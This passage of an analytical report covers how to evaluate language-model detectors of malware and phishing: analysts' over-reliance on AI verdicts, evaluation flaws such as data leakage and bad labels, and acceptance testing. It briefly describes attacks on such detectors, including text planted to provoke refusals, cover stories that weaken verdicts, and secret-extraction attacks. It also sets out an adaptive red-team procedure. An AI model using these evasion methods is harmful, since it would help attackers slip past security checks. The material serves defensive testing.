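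Bono found that analysts did not make significantly more errors when the agent wrongly called an email malicious, and concluded that they don't accept those verdicts without checking them. But with only one such email per analyst, the trial could easily have missed an increase of 20 percentage points.

Analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict from the agent still caught 54% of the threats, while a system that closes these emails automatically catches none. Bono sees little point in showing analysts the emails the agent clears, because they tend to agree with its verdict. But in the example of 1,000 reports, analysts reading the 880 cleared emails would find about 13 of the 24 missed threats. They would need about 26 hours and would wrongly flag about 120 harmless emails. (The trial's table gives its times in seconds, but they add up only as minutes.) Many teams can't spare that much time,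 but the decision also depends on how much damage 13 successful phishing emails would do. Hiding the agent's verdict would probably help analysts catch more threats, but also produce more false alarms.

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people judged phishing emails and network intrusions with a language model's help. After seeing the model's advice, they changed 28 wrong answers to right ones and 8 right answers to wrong ones. In another 14 cases, they ignored correct advice. They followed the advice more often when it sounded definite, even when it was wrong. Since stated confidence is often a poor guide to accuracy, a detector that always gives definite answers will mislead people more often than one that gives tentative answers when the evidence is weak.

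The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Security teams face a similar difference in effort, since they can accept a "harmless" verdict with one click but have to start an investigation if they disagree.

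For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. False alarms have long been the main complaint in this work, and earlier studies link them to exhaustion and burnout. As the interviewees handed more work to language models, their concern shifted towards attacks missed because people trust the model too much. Most valued the models for reports and summaries but rejected them for detecting attacks or analysing incidents. They also felt that competition left them little choice but to adopt the models. All the interviewees had used language models before, so the sample excludes practitioners who avoid them.

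A field study of GPT-4 in one security operations centre found a similar division of labour. Over ten months, 45 analysts sent the model 3,090 queries. According to the summary in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), 31% of the queries were about understanding commands and 22% about writing or editing text. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) adds that the analysts made the decisions themselves. However, they could choose whether to consult the chatbot, which is very different from receiving a verdict with every alert.

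Explanations don't necessarily protect analysts from wrong verdicts. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues in which analysts made little use of a deployed tool that explained its output, and the tool didn't make them more accurate.

Feedback seems to help more. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the right answer after each trial adjusted how much they relied on a language model. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded people as often as one that had been right four times. Analysts who use a triage agent get very uneven feedback, since they find out about the false alarms they investigate but may never learn of the real attacks whose alerts the agent closed.

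## Flaws in published evaluations and how much they distort results

Many published accuracy figures for malware and phishing detectors are probably too high. Researchers have measured how much some common testing flaws change the scores, and the largest effects exceed 0.6 on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Almost all of these measurements come from conventional classifiers or related tasks, so readers can't correct a language model's score by subtracting them.

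### Two audits of security research

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences, including six about malware detection, for ten flaws. Every paper had at least three of them. The most common was test data that didn't represent the real problem, which affected 90% of the papers at least partly. In 73%, the detector had benefited from information it wouldn't have in practice. Only 22% of the flaws were acknowledged in the papers.

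Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors, and all 49 who replied agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the flaws. Only 46% thought it was easy to avoid misreading results when attacks are rare, although correcting for this requires little more than Bayes' rule and a plausible estimate of how common attacks are.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) is a similar audit of research on language models. It checked 72 papers from eight security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 for nine flaws. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the flaws the audit found.

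These papers are a poor match for malware and phishing research, so their figures apply to it only by analogy. The largest group, 24 papers, is about the security of language models themselves, and the next largest, 15 papers, is about using models to find vulnerabilities in code. None of the papers is about detecting malware, and only *KnowPhish* is about detecting phishing pages.

### Training on the future

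Researchers often test a classifier by splitting a collection into ten random parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and repeating until they have tested on every part. If the collection covers several years, the classifier trains on some malware that appeared after the items it is tested on, which a detector in real use cannot do.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) compared random splits of Android apps, 10% of them malicious, with training on apps from 2014 and testing on later ones. An extended version (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the same comparison on a larger collection.

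| Classifier | Apps | F1, random split | F1, split by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 129,728 from 2014–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 129,728 from 2014–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| DREBIN | 259,230 from 2014–2018 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin | 259,230 from 2014–2018 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The random split also gave the classifiers more training data, so dates explain only part of the drop. Windows detectors may lose less, since Kan and colleagues found weaker concept drift in Windows programs and PDF files. In the Trident study, the decision trees' F1 fell by only about 0.07 over a year.

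An unrealistic share of malware can distort F1 even more. Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on a mix that was 90% malware and tested it on later apps. Its F1 was 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malicious and 0.30 when 10% were. The 0.96 is unimpressive, because a program that flagged every app in that test would have scored 0.95.

Kan and colleagues propose three rules. All training items should be older than all test items, the benign and malicious items in each test period should come from the same dates, and the share of malware should be realistic. Taking benign and malicious items from different dates can make scores too high or too low. It raised DREBIN's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77 in the first collection but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 in the second.

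The first two rules require dated samples, which are easier to find for malware than for benign files. The third requires a large number of benign files if malware is very rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a test with 1,000 malicious files would need 999,000 benign ones. Evaluators can instead measure recall and the false positive rate on smaller sets and calculate precision for the real prevalence, though they still need thousands of benign files to establish a very low false positive rate.

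### Data leakage

The developer of a prompted language model may already have trained it on the test files or on articles about them, so splitting a collection by date doesn't solve the problem. Evertz and colleagues give two figures for the share of papers affected by this data leakage, 57% in one passage and 65% in another. Most of these are suspected cases. The reviewers marked leakage as fully present in 21% of the papers and as likely in another 38%, typically because the test data had been public before the model's training ended. Leakage was also one of the flaws on which the reviewers agreed least.

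To measure the effect, the researchers fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small model for code, to find vulnerabilities and deliberately added some test items to its training data. Adding a fifth of the test set raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11, and adding more raised it further, almost in proportion.

The model trained ten times on the test items and their correct answers, which is a severe form of leakage. A general model may have seen a malware sample only once, without a label. In a second experiment, the researchers gave seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 developers' notes from a public vulnerability dataset. None of the models completed any of them, even approximately.

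This is reassuring, but a model might remember that a program is malicious without being able to reproduce its code. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) notes that tests of whether a text was in a large model's training data do little better than chance. Even a successful test wouldn't measure how much seeing the text in training had raised the model's score.

The best remedy is to test on items that appeared after the model's training data ends. Saul and colleagues showed that this is feasible for malware, but new benign files are harder to get. Where fresh items are unavailable, researchers can at least disclose the risk that the model saw the test items in training. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) reports that only 58 of 177 papers on language models in software engineering did so.

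### Labels from antivirus votes

Researchers rarely have time to analyse every file, so many label files by the number of antivirus products on VirusTotal that flag them. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four products flagged it and as benign if none did. They left out apps flagged by one to three products, about 13% of the archive they drew on, because including them could have been unfair to classifiers built with a different threshold. Arp and colleagues advise against removing uncertain items from a test. A detector in use has to judge those items too, and they are probably the hardest to classify.

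The scanners' votes also change over time. *Maat* (2020) tested several voting rules on hand-labelled apps. For recent apps, requiring three or four votes gave more accurate labels than requiring one vote or half of all votes, but the rules' accuracy shifted within four months. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) traces part of this shift to VirusTotal dropping scanners that had correctly flagged two malicious apps. A detector's score can therefore rise or fall even if the detector stays the same.

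A more basic problem is that labels based on antivirus verdicts can't show that a language model is better than the antivirus products. The test counts a false alarm when the model catches malware that all the products miss, and a miss when it clears a harmless file that they wrongly flag. In VirusTotal's one-day test, a rule that labels a file as malware if any one product flags it would have mislabelled 30 harmless Apple programs, because Microsoft's product wrongly flagged them.

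One remedy is to wait for the antivirus votes to settle, which Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence takes about a year. But a newer model may have trained on the files by then, so waiting raises the risk of data leakage. A test of a current model on current malware therefore needs people to check labels by hand, at least for a random sample and for every file on which the detector and the label disagree. This requires skilled analysts, whose time the detector is supposed to save.

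### Old email collections

Companies rarely publish their email, so researchers keep using the same few collections. *MeAJOR Corpus* (2025) lists the main ones, including 517,401 emails from Enron, 11,527 phishing emails in the Nazario collection and 6,047 emails from SpamAssassin. Toth and colleagues note that most widely used collections predate 2010. Some have also lost the full web addresses, attachment names and sender domains that a modern detector would use.

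Combining old collections can make the task too easy. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) describes a dataset of 2,500 legitimate emails, all from Enron, and 2,500 phishing emails, all from Nazario and dated 2015 or later. Enron collapsed in 2001, so the phishing emails are more than a decade newer than the legitimate ones. A model fine-tuned on this dataset could do well by learning to recognise old office mail from an energy company. Bista and colleagues told email collections apart with a simple classifier, which shows how easy such a shortcut can be.

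Toth and colleagues cite a test in which conventional classifiers trained on old email collections lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on newer emails. A language model had written the newer emails, so the age gap may not explain the whole drop.

Researchers need connections to get recent phishing emails. For *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026), researchers obtained 3.8 million, covering 13 months, through a partnership with the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition. They had to remove details that could identify recipients before giving the emails to a commercial model. They also discarded hidden text because they were studying what recipients see. Anyone testing a detector would need to keep that text because attackers use it to evade detection.

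Recent legitimate email is harder to get because it is private. Al Barwani and colleagues collected 250 genuine emails from volunteers, a sample large enough to reveal a false positive rate of 12% but far too small to confirm one of 0.1%.

### Near-duplicates

Attackers reuse their work, so a dataset may contain hundreds of slightly different copies of one program or email. If some copies are in the training data and others are in the test set, a classifier can score well just by recognising what it was trained on. Pendlebury and colleagues warn that training on a single member of a malware family may be enough to detect many others in that family.

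Near-duplicates in a collection make a model's results look more certain than they are, even when the model is only prompted and not trained on the collection. Detecting a hundred copies of one phishing email counts as a hundred successes but provides little more evidence than detecting one. The malicious Python packages in the collection used by Guo and colleagues included near-duplicates.

Exact copies are easy to remove. Removing them, along with incomplete emails, cut the Anti-Phishing Working Group's 3.8 million emails to 2.9 million. Near-duplicates are harder to remove because someone has to decide how similar two items must be to count as duplicates. Researchers can group items by malware family or phishing campaign, keep each group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test set, and report how many groups the test contains. This takes extra work, and it widens the error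 margins because it leaves fewer independent items.

### Benign items from a different source

Malicious and benign samples often come from different sources, and a classifier may learn to recognise the source. Arp and colleagues measured this by combining 10,000 benign apps from Google's app store first with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, then with 1,000 malicious apps from Google's store.

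DREBIN's recall was 96.4% with malware from the Chinese stores and 84.6% with malware from Google's store. The recall of a second classifier, OPSEQS, was 88.3% and 73.4%. DREBIN's accuracy barely changed, from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were benign. DREBIN's five strongest signs of a benign app included the web address of Google's store.

Saul and colleagues cite a similar problem in a collection of sandbox reports, where the word "Spotify" appeared in 3% of the samples, all of them malware. They argue that a language model writing detection rules would know that Spotify is a music service. This knowledge is an advantage over a conventional classifier, but it doesn't make the test fair, because the language model's false positive rate will also look too low if the benign items are unusually easy. The Python package test, for example, used only short benign packages. CyberSOCEval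 had no benign items.

Taking malicious and benign samples from the same source, with similar dates and sizes, removes many of these shortcuts. But a source that screens its files carefully may contain little malware, and matching by size can exclude the large benign files that a detector must classify in practice. Arp and colleagues suggest building several test sets and analysing each separately. Using a matched set and a realistic one would show both whether a detector relies on shortcuts and how well it performs on ordinary files, but would take roughly twice the work.

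### The SBAN dataset

The dataset described in *SBAN* (Jelodar, Meymani and colleagues, 2025) has several of these problems. It is a collection of more than three million programs for training and testing language models. Each program is supposed to come as source code, assembly code (a readable form of machine instructions), a binary file and a description in words. The benign programs come from two collections of ordinary code, while much of the malware is compiled Windows software that the researchers had to decompile. A model could therefore tell many of the malicious samples from the benign ones by recognising decompiled code.

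In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *LLM-driven Malware Analysis across Code Representations*, Folkertsma (2026) examined the part of SBAN that comes from MalwareBazaar, a public malware collection. About 36% of the samples lacked source code, the evidence for their label, or both. In some, the source code field contained only a placeholder such as "paste your full source code here", yet a language model had written evidence about the missing code. The exact share is uncertain because Folkertsma identified placeholders by searching for words such as "here" and "additional", which could also occur in real code.

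Folkertsma then had Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, check 500 of the remaining samples labelled malware and 500 labelled benign. It judged 59% of the 1,000 labels to be wrong, including 98% of the malware labels. These figures are weak evidence about the true error rate because the thesis reports no human check of the model's judgments. The model gave the same answer in three runs for 99% of samples, but it could still be consistently wrong.

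The samples' origin is another reason for doubt. MalwareBazaar lists only malicious files, so all 1,000 samples should have come from malware, including those labelled benign. Yet the figures imply that the model classified about 890 of them as benign. It may have missed signs of malware, or the decompiled code may not have included the malicious part. In either case, SBAN's labels are unreliable.

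The same problem affects the thesis's main finding, that Qwen detected malware about twice as often from source code as from binary code. Folkertsma used only the 121 malware samples whose labels Qwen had approved after reading their source code. The test therefore used only malware that Qwen had already recognised from source code.

Evertz and colleagues recommend that several people check a random subset of any labels written by a language model and report how often they agree. Even an hour of reading random samples from SBAN would probably have revealed the placeholders.

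### One name, several models

A product name such as "GPT-4" can refer to different versions over time. Evertz and colleagues found that 74% of the papers they reviewed didn't identify their models precisely enough for others to repeat the work, and another 12.5% did so for only some of their models. None of the papers discussed the problem.

To show why the exact model version matters, the researchers repeated a hate speech test whose original paper had named only "GPT-4". Recall was 82% with one version, 41% with a second and 62% with a third. These differences overstate the effect of a silent update, because the third model was GPT-4.1, which has its own name, and the researchers elsewhere list the second under GPT-4 Turbo. Their test of attacks meant to make a model reveal a secret gives a better comparison. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and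 16.1% against another. For three versions of GPT-4o, the rate was never above about 1%, so some updates matter much more than others.

Open models have a similar problem, because people often run compressed copies that need less memory. In the same test, attacks on one copy of CodeLlama 7B succeeded 18% of the time without compression and 70% with the strongest compression. A security team that runs a compressed copy can't rely on results for the full model.

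Researchers can report the model's exact version, its compression level, the date and whether they used a chatbot or a programming interface in a few lines, but others may still be unable to repeat the test because companies withdraw old versions. Saul and colleagues lost access to Gemini 3 Pro partway through their leakage check and had to switch to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hosted model's performance can also change with the load on the service, according to *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), which covers AI agents that test computer security. The paper recommends running the systems being compared at the same time, or as close together as possible.

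### Results that are old when they appear

Research and publication take time, so many results describe models that few people would still choose. Balan and colleagues' 2025 comparison used Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Chawla and Prasad's 2026 paper included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, both at least a year old by then.

Eight of the 15 vulnerability detection papers that Evertz and colleagues reviewed used at least one model that could read no more than 512 tokens, although about half of the vulnerable functions in three common datasets were longer than that. Current models can read far more, so results affected by that limit are of little use now. Length still matters for malware, as Cloudflare found with scripts of more than 3 MB.

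A newer model doesn't necessarily fix an older one's weaknesses. In the MalTotal study, Gemini 3 Pro raised far more false alarms than the much older GPT-4o. Evertz and colleagues found that 47% of the papers applied their conclusions, at least in part, to models they hadn't tested. A weakness found in an older model is a good reason to test a newer model for it, but poor evidence of whether the newer model has it.

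Researchers can keep their results from going out of date as quickly by publishing their prompts, code and test items, so that others can repeat the test on each new model. A drawback is that companies may then train their next models on the published items. Keeping some items private avoids this, but outsiders then can't check the labels on those items.

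## Testing a detector before relying on it

Published results can help a security team decide which detectors to try, but the team's own mail and files will differ from the test collections, sometimes enough to make the error rates several times higher. The team therefore needs an acceptance test, a trial run before a system goes into service. The team should write down the pass marks before seeing any results, because a disappointing false positive rate is easy to excuse afterwards.

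### What will the verdict do?

Before testing a detector, the team has to decide what action each verdict will trigger, because the same detector can be good enough to advise an analyst and far too unreliable to block email.

| Use of the verdict | Most harmful error | What to measure | Condition for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising an analyst who reads every item | The analyst believes a wrong "harmless" verdict | Analysts' errors with and without the detector | Analysts miss no more attacks with it |
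| Ordering a queue | A real attack lands near the bottom | How long malicious items wait | Analysts reach the malicious items in time |
| Closing alerts | A real attack gets closed | Share of closed alerts that were attacks | Analysts keep checking a random sample of closed alerts |
| Blocking automatically | Legitimate mail or software stops working | False positive rate, including on difficult benign items | Fast release and a cap on the number of blocks |

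A model's errors do the least harm when it only advises an analyst, but a wrong verdict can still mislead the analyst, as it did in Bono's trial. Testing the model alone can't measure this effect, so the test should compare analysts who see the model's verdicts with analysts who judge the same items without them.

Closing alerts requires much stronger evidence. With 80% precision and recall, as in that trial, and 12% of reports malicious, about 2.7% of the closed alerts would be real attacks. By the rule of three, a team would have to check 300 randomly chosen closed alerts and find no attacks to be 95% confident that the share is below 1%. Even a 1% share would mean about nine attacks among 880 closed alerts.

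When a system blocks items automatically, nobody reviews them first. The acceptable number of false alarms then depends on the harm to people who needed the blocked emails or programs, rather than on analysts' time. Those people may not complain, since a clerk who never sees an invoice doesn't know it is missing.

### How many false alarms can the team afford?

Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails a day, nearly all of them benign, and its analysts have time to review 50 false alarms a day. The detector's false positive rate can then be at most about 50 / 100,000, or 0.05%. At ten minutes each, those reviews would take one analyst just over eight hours.

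The analysts also have to handle the correct flags, since they can't tell which ones are correct without looking. If 100 of the emails are phishing and the detector catches 90, those 90 flags and the 50 false alarms add up to 140 a day, which take more than 23 hours to review. The analysts therefore have only the time left after handling real attacks to review false alarms.

To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.05%, a team needs to test it on at least 6,000 benign emails with no false alarms, by the rule of three. Good detectors would often fail a test this small. A detector with a true rate of 0.01%, a fifth of the limit, has a 45% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 6,000 emails. With 30,000 emails, the team can accept up to eight false alarms at the same confidence level, and the same detector would pass more than 99% of the time.

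A false positive rate of 0.05% is very hard for a language model to achieve. At 2%, near the low end of the published email tests, the company would get about 2,000 false alarms a day. Giving the model fewer emails would be more realistic. If cheaper filters settle the clear cases and leave 2,000 uncertain emails a day, the model can raise 50 false alarms at a rate of about 2.5%. But uncertain emails are harder to classify, so the team has to measure the false positive rate on those emails rather than on ordinary mail.

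### Collecting the test items

The benign items should come from the organisation's own recent traffic. A random sample gives the overall false positive rate. A separate set of difficult emails, such as real password resets, invoices from new suppliers and messages in other languages, can reveal weaknesses that a random sample may miss. The team should count a newsletter sent to 3,000 employees as one item.

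Malicious items can come from confirmed incidents, employees' reports and mail that other tools blocked. They should be newer than the model's training data, to limit data leakage. Most organisations will have far fewer malicious items than benign ones, which makes estimates of recall less precise. If a detector catches 180 of 200, for example, its true recall could be anywhere from about 85 to 93%. Recall on new attacks may be lower, since a person or tool has already noticed every attack in the test set.

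The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body of security companies and test laboratories, suggests a partial remedy in its *Scam and Phishing Testing Guidelines* (2026). Testers can create fake people with a realistic online presence and collect the scams they receive. This can catch attacks that no existing tool has flagged, but it won't attract a fraudster who studies one particular company.

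AMTSO also warns that scam websites often disappear quickly. Testers should confirm that a page still works before counting a failure to flag it as a miss. They can build harmless imitations instead, but many products rely on a site's reputation, and a new imitation has none.

The team should set aside some of the items until the end. If it uses all of them to improve the prompt and choose the threshold, it will have nothing left for a fair test.

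### Fixing the version and repeating the runs

Before the final test, the team fixes the model version, the prompt, the temperature, the threshold and the rules for shortening long files. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), which cover products that protect AI agents, tell testers to record the model version, the sampling settings and any relevant safety settings. Safety settings matter for a malware detector too, because a guardrail can stop the model from analysing a file.

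The same version of a model can give different answers to the same input. If it flags a particular phishing email 80% of the time, it will probably flag the email in a single test. But if an attacker sends the email to ten employees and the model judges each copy separately, the chance that at least one copy gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

Where such variation matters, AMTSO recommends repeating the test and reporting all the outcomes rather than a single pass or fail, but it leaves the number of runs to the tester. Five runs per item would reveal most of the badly unstable verdicts, but not the rare failures. Testing 1,000 emails five times still covers only 1,000 different emails.

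### Refusals, errors and downgrades

A detector abstains when it refuses, times out, gives an unreadable answer or answers "unknown". Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 malicious emails, clears four and abstains on six. It stops 90% of the attacks if the mail system delivers those six emails, and 96% if the system holds them. The team should report abstentions separately for malicious and benign items, because a single recall figure doesn't show whether the tester counted abstentions as detections or misses.

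A system should never treat an abstention as a clean verdict, because attackers already plant text in malware to provoke refusals.

When a detector abstains, the file or message needs further checks that work differently, such as running it in a sandbox, comparing it with known signatures or looking up the age of the sender's domain. A second language model may not help much. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems that models used as safeguards may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor.

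Sending every abstention to a person isn't practical either. If the detector abstains on 1% of the company's mail, analysts would get 1,000 extra emails a day, 20 times the budget for false alarms. An attacker could also flood the queue on purpose. Abstentions should therefore go through automatic checks first, and the test should set a separate limit on the abstention rate.

Downgrading a verdict from "malicious" to "suspicious" can do as much harm as changing it to "benign". A system that blocks only "malicious" files would have let through the 25 programs that GPT-5.5 Pro rated less than malicious in the cover-story test. Testers should therefore count every change that leads to a weaker action, even if the new verdict still sounds cautious.

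### Running beside the existing tools

Next, the team runs the detector on live traffic and records its verdicts without acting on them, while the existing tools continue to protect the organisation. The trial should last long enough to include unusual but legitimate mail, such as month-end invoices.

Analysts can measure the false positive rate by reading only the flagged items, because every false alarm is among them. At the tolerable rate in the example, they would read about 50 false alarms a day plus the correct flags, and nobody would have to label the other 99,860 emails.

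Finding misses is much harder. If ten phishing emails a day get past the detector, an analyst checking a random sample would have to read about 10,000 emails to find one. Analysts can find more by reading emails that employees report, that the detector and existing tools disagree on, or that scored just below the threshold. This produces a useful list of mistakes but not an unbiased estimate of recall, because it will still leave out attacks that nobody suspects.

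The trial should also measure cost and delay. For products that protect agents, AMTSO suggests timing the same work with the product off, in monitoring-only mode and with blocking on. A mail team can make the same comparison with its detector.

### Attacking the detector adaptively

The trial on live traffic leaves a large gap, because attackers have no reason to adapt to a detector that blocks nothing. The team has to adapt the attacks itself. In an adaptive attack, testers who know the detector's defences design their attack around them and revise it after each result. A fixed list of known tricks is a weaker test, because the developers may have built the defences to stop exactly those tricks.

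NIST recommends that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it. It observes that new defences often look very powerful until someone tries an unforeseen kind of attack. For a detector, the work could go as follows:

1. Give the testers the prompt, the threshold, the rules for shortening files and any other defences.
2. Start with malicious items that the detector reliably catches.
3. Alter them, look at the new verdicts and try again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
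4. Confirm that each altered program still does its work, or that each altered email still makes its request.
5. Record every benign verdict, downgrade and abstention.

The testers should try the methods that worked in published tests, including rewritten code, cover stories, very large files and text that provokes a refusal. They should also attack the ordinary software around the model, such as any that selects excerpts or checks where claims come from.

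An attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. In the attack by He and colleagues, two extra queries more than doubled the success rate. A team could report results at, for example, one, ten and 100 attempts, which would also show how much the team gains by limiting how often an outsider can test the detector.

After each fix, the team has to measure false alarms again, because the fix may work partly by making the model flag more of everything, as happened with Gemma 3 on phishing pages. NIST recommends evaluating accuracy and resistance to attack together, although it concedes that this requires more resources and can fail to show which of two defences is better.

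A good pass mark would cover the whole chain of checks, such as the share of altered emails that reach an inbox after 100 attempts. Requiring zero successful attacks is unrealistic if the testers are skilled. Even a detector that met that standard could be vulnerable, since NIST notes that evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could do. NIST argues that testing is still worthwhile because closing off many routes can make an attack too hard for most attackers.

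### Limits, monitoring and a way back

A detector that passes should start with the least power that makes it useful. If it blocks email, a cap on blocks per hour can limit the damage from a faulty update. Once the detector reaches the cap, it stops blocking on its own and alerts a person. Emails it would have blocked after that need another check, because otherwise an attacker could trigger the cap and then send the real attack.

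The team also needs to watch for changes in the number of flags. If a detector normally raises 50 false alarms a day and they occur independently, it would raise more than 70 by chance on fewer than 1% of days. Real mail arrives in batches, so the count will vary more than that, and the team can use the trial on live traffic to measure how much. A sudden fall in flags also deserves attention. There may be fewer attacks, or attackers may have found a way past the detector.

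Misses don't show up in the flag count, so analysts should keep reading a random sample of cleared items. The team can also submit the same few hundred items with known labels every day. A change in those verdicts would suggest that the model, its guardrails or some other part of the system has changed.

A rollback plan should let a team quickly restore the previous version of the detector and release everything the new one wrongly blocked. Customers of a hosted model may be unable to restore the old version if the provider has withdrawn it, so they should keep their older detector or fixed rules ready and practise switching to them before an emergency.

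A detector needs retesting whenever its model version, prompt or threshold changes. Even a new model version that the provider presents as an improvement can raise more false alarms. The team can rerun the stored items automatically, then run the old and new versions side by side on live traffic for a few days. An unchanged detector also needs occasional retesting because, as NIST points out, a new attack can make an old assessment wrong.

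### What the official guidance covers

Existing guidance supplies parts of this test, but most of it deals with other products or other questions.

AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) covers fair conduct between testers and vendors. Testers have to explain their method, their scoring and where their samples come from. Vendors that formally take part must disclose any important difference between the product they submit and the one they sell. Buyers would benefit from the same disclosure, since a vendor could demonstrate a detector with a more expensive model than customers get.

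AMTSO states that its testing standard does not guarantee accurate results. The standard also lists "most recent major release" as an example of an acceptable version policy, which is too vague for a hosted model that may change during the test.

The agent guidelines come closest to covering repeated runs and unclear outcomes. According to its *Documents* page, AMTSO adopted them on 2 September 2026, after a draft in June. The draft excludes ordinary email and malware protection unless it is part of how a product protects agents. It also treats refusals differently. An agent that refuses a harmful instruction may prevent the attack, whereas a detector that refuses to analyse malware may let the attack through.

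The phishing guidelines cover the right kind of threat and require tests for false alarms, but they don't set an acceptable false-alarm rate. They recommend only an "appropriate level" of false-alarm testing relative to the number of scams, which could lead a tester to use far too few legitimate emails. The number needed depends on the false-alarm rate the tester wants to establish, so the example requires 6,000 legitimate emails whether the test includes 50 scams or 5,000.

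Independent antivirus laboratories publish false-alarm results. In March 2026, Kaspersky's product had two false alarms, Microsoft's three and Panda's 54, according to AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026). The laboratory tolerates ten before it lowers a product's score. These counts are useful for comparing products tested on the same files, but a buyer can't convert them into false positive rates because the report doesn't state the number of clean files tested. AV-Comparatives also counts several false alarms in the same application as one, which makes sense for a comparison but can understate how many alerts analysts would get.

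The web tests are too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Test Methodology* specifies at least 100 legitimate online-banking cases, but even if a detector raises no false alarms on 100 cases, that can't establish a rate below about 3%. AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows* describes a check on several hundred popular websites, but popular sites are probably the least likely to cause false alarms, so a small supplier's website would be a harder test.

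NIST makes the clearest case for adaptive testing, but it deliberately does not cover how organisations should decide whether to use a system given the attacks and the limits of the defences. A team therefore has to set its own pass marks.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares a language model to a "confusable deputy", a system that an attacker can trick into using its authority for the attacker's benefit. A detector's authority may be the power to close an alert. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC's David C advises that a language model may be the wrong choice if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. This is a sensible principle, and it counts against letting a model close alerts that nothing else will check. A team still needs tests to find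 out how large the remaining risk is.

### Is this too slow and expensive?

One objection to this testing is that few security teams have time for it. Models change every few months, some attacks succeed within minutes, and NIST describes adversarial testing as difficult and time-consuming. A long trial also delays any benefit from a detector that catches attacks other tools miss.

Testing would take a modest amount of staff time for the company in the example. Reviewing 50 false alarms a day for two weeks, at ten minutes each, takes about 117 hours. Having two people attack the detector for a week would add roughly 80. An untested detector with a 2% false positive rate would create about 333 hours of reviews on its first day. The team would switch it off long before spending that much time, so missed attacks are a stronger reason to test. A detector that marks attacks as safe creates no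 extra work and may appear to be working for months.

The delay is also shorter than it may seem, because the existing tools stay on during the trial and analysts can act at once on any flag that turns out to be a real attack. Later tests can reuse the stored items and much of the software. The adaptive attack is harder to reuse, because replaying old attacks tests the detector only against a fixed list. A reasonable compromise is to replay the old attacks on every new version and have people design new ones at least once a year and before the detector is given more authority.

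A small company with no analysts can't do most of this, but it can ask the vendor how many benign items were in the test, which model version was tested, and what happens when the model gives no answer. If the vendor can't answer, the company can still use the detector for advice, but should not let it block email or close alerts on its own.
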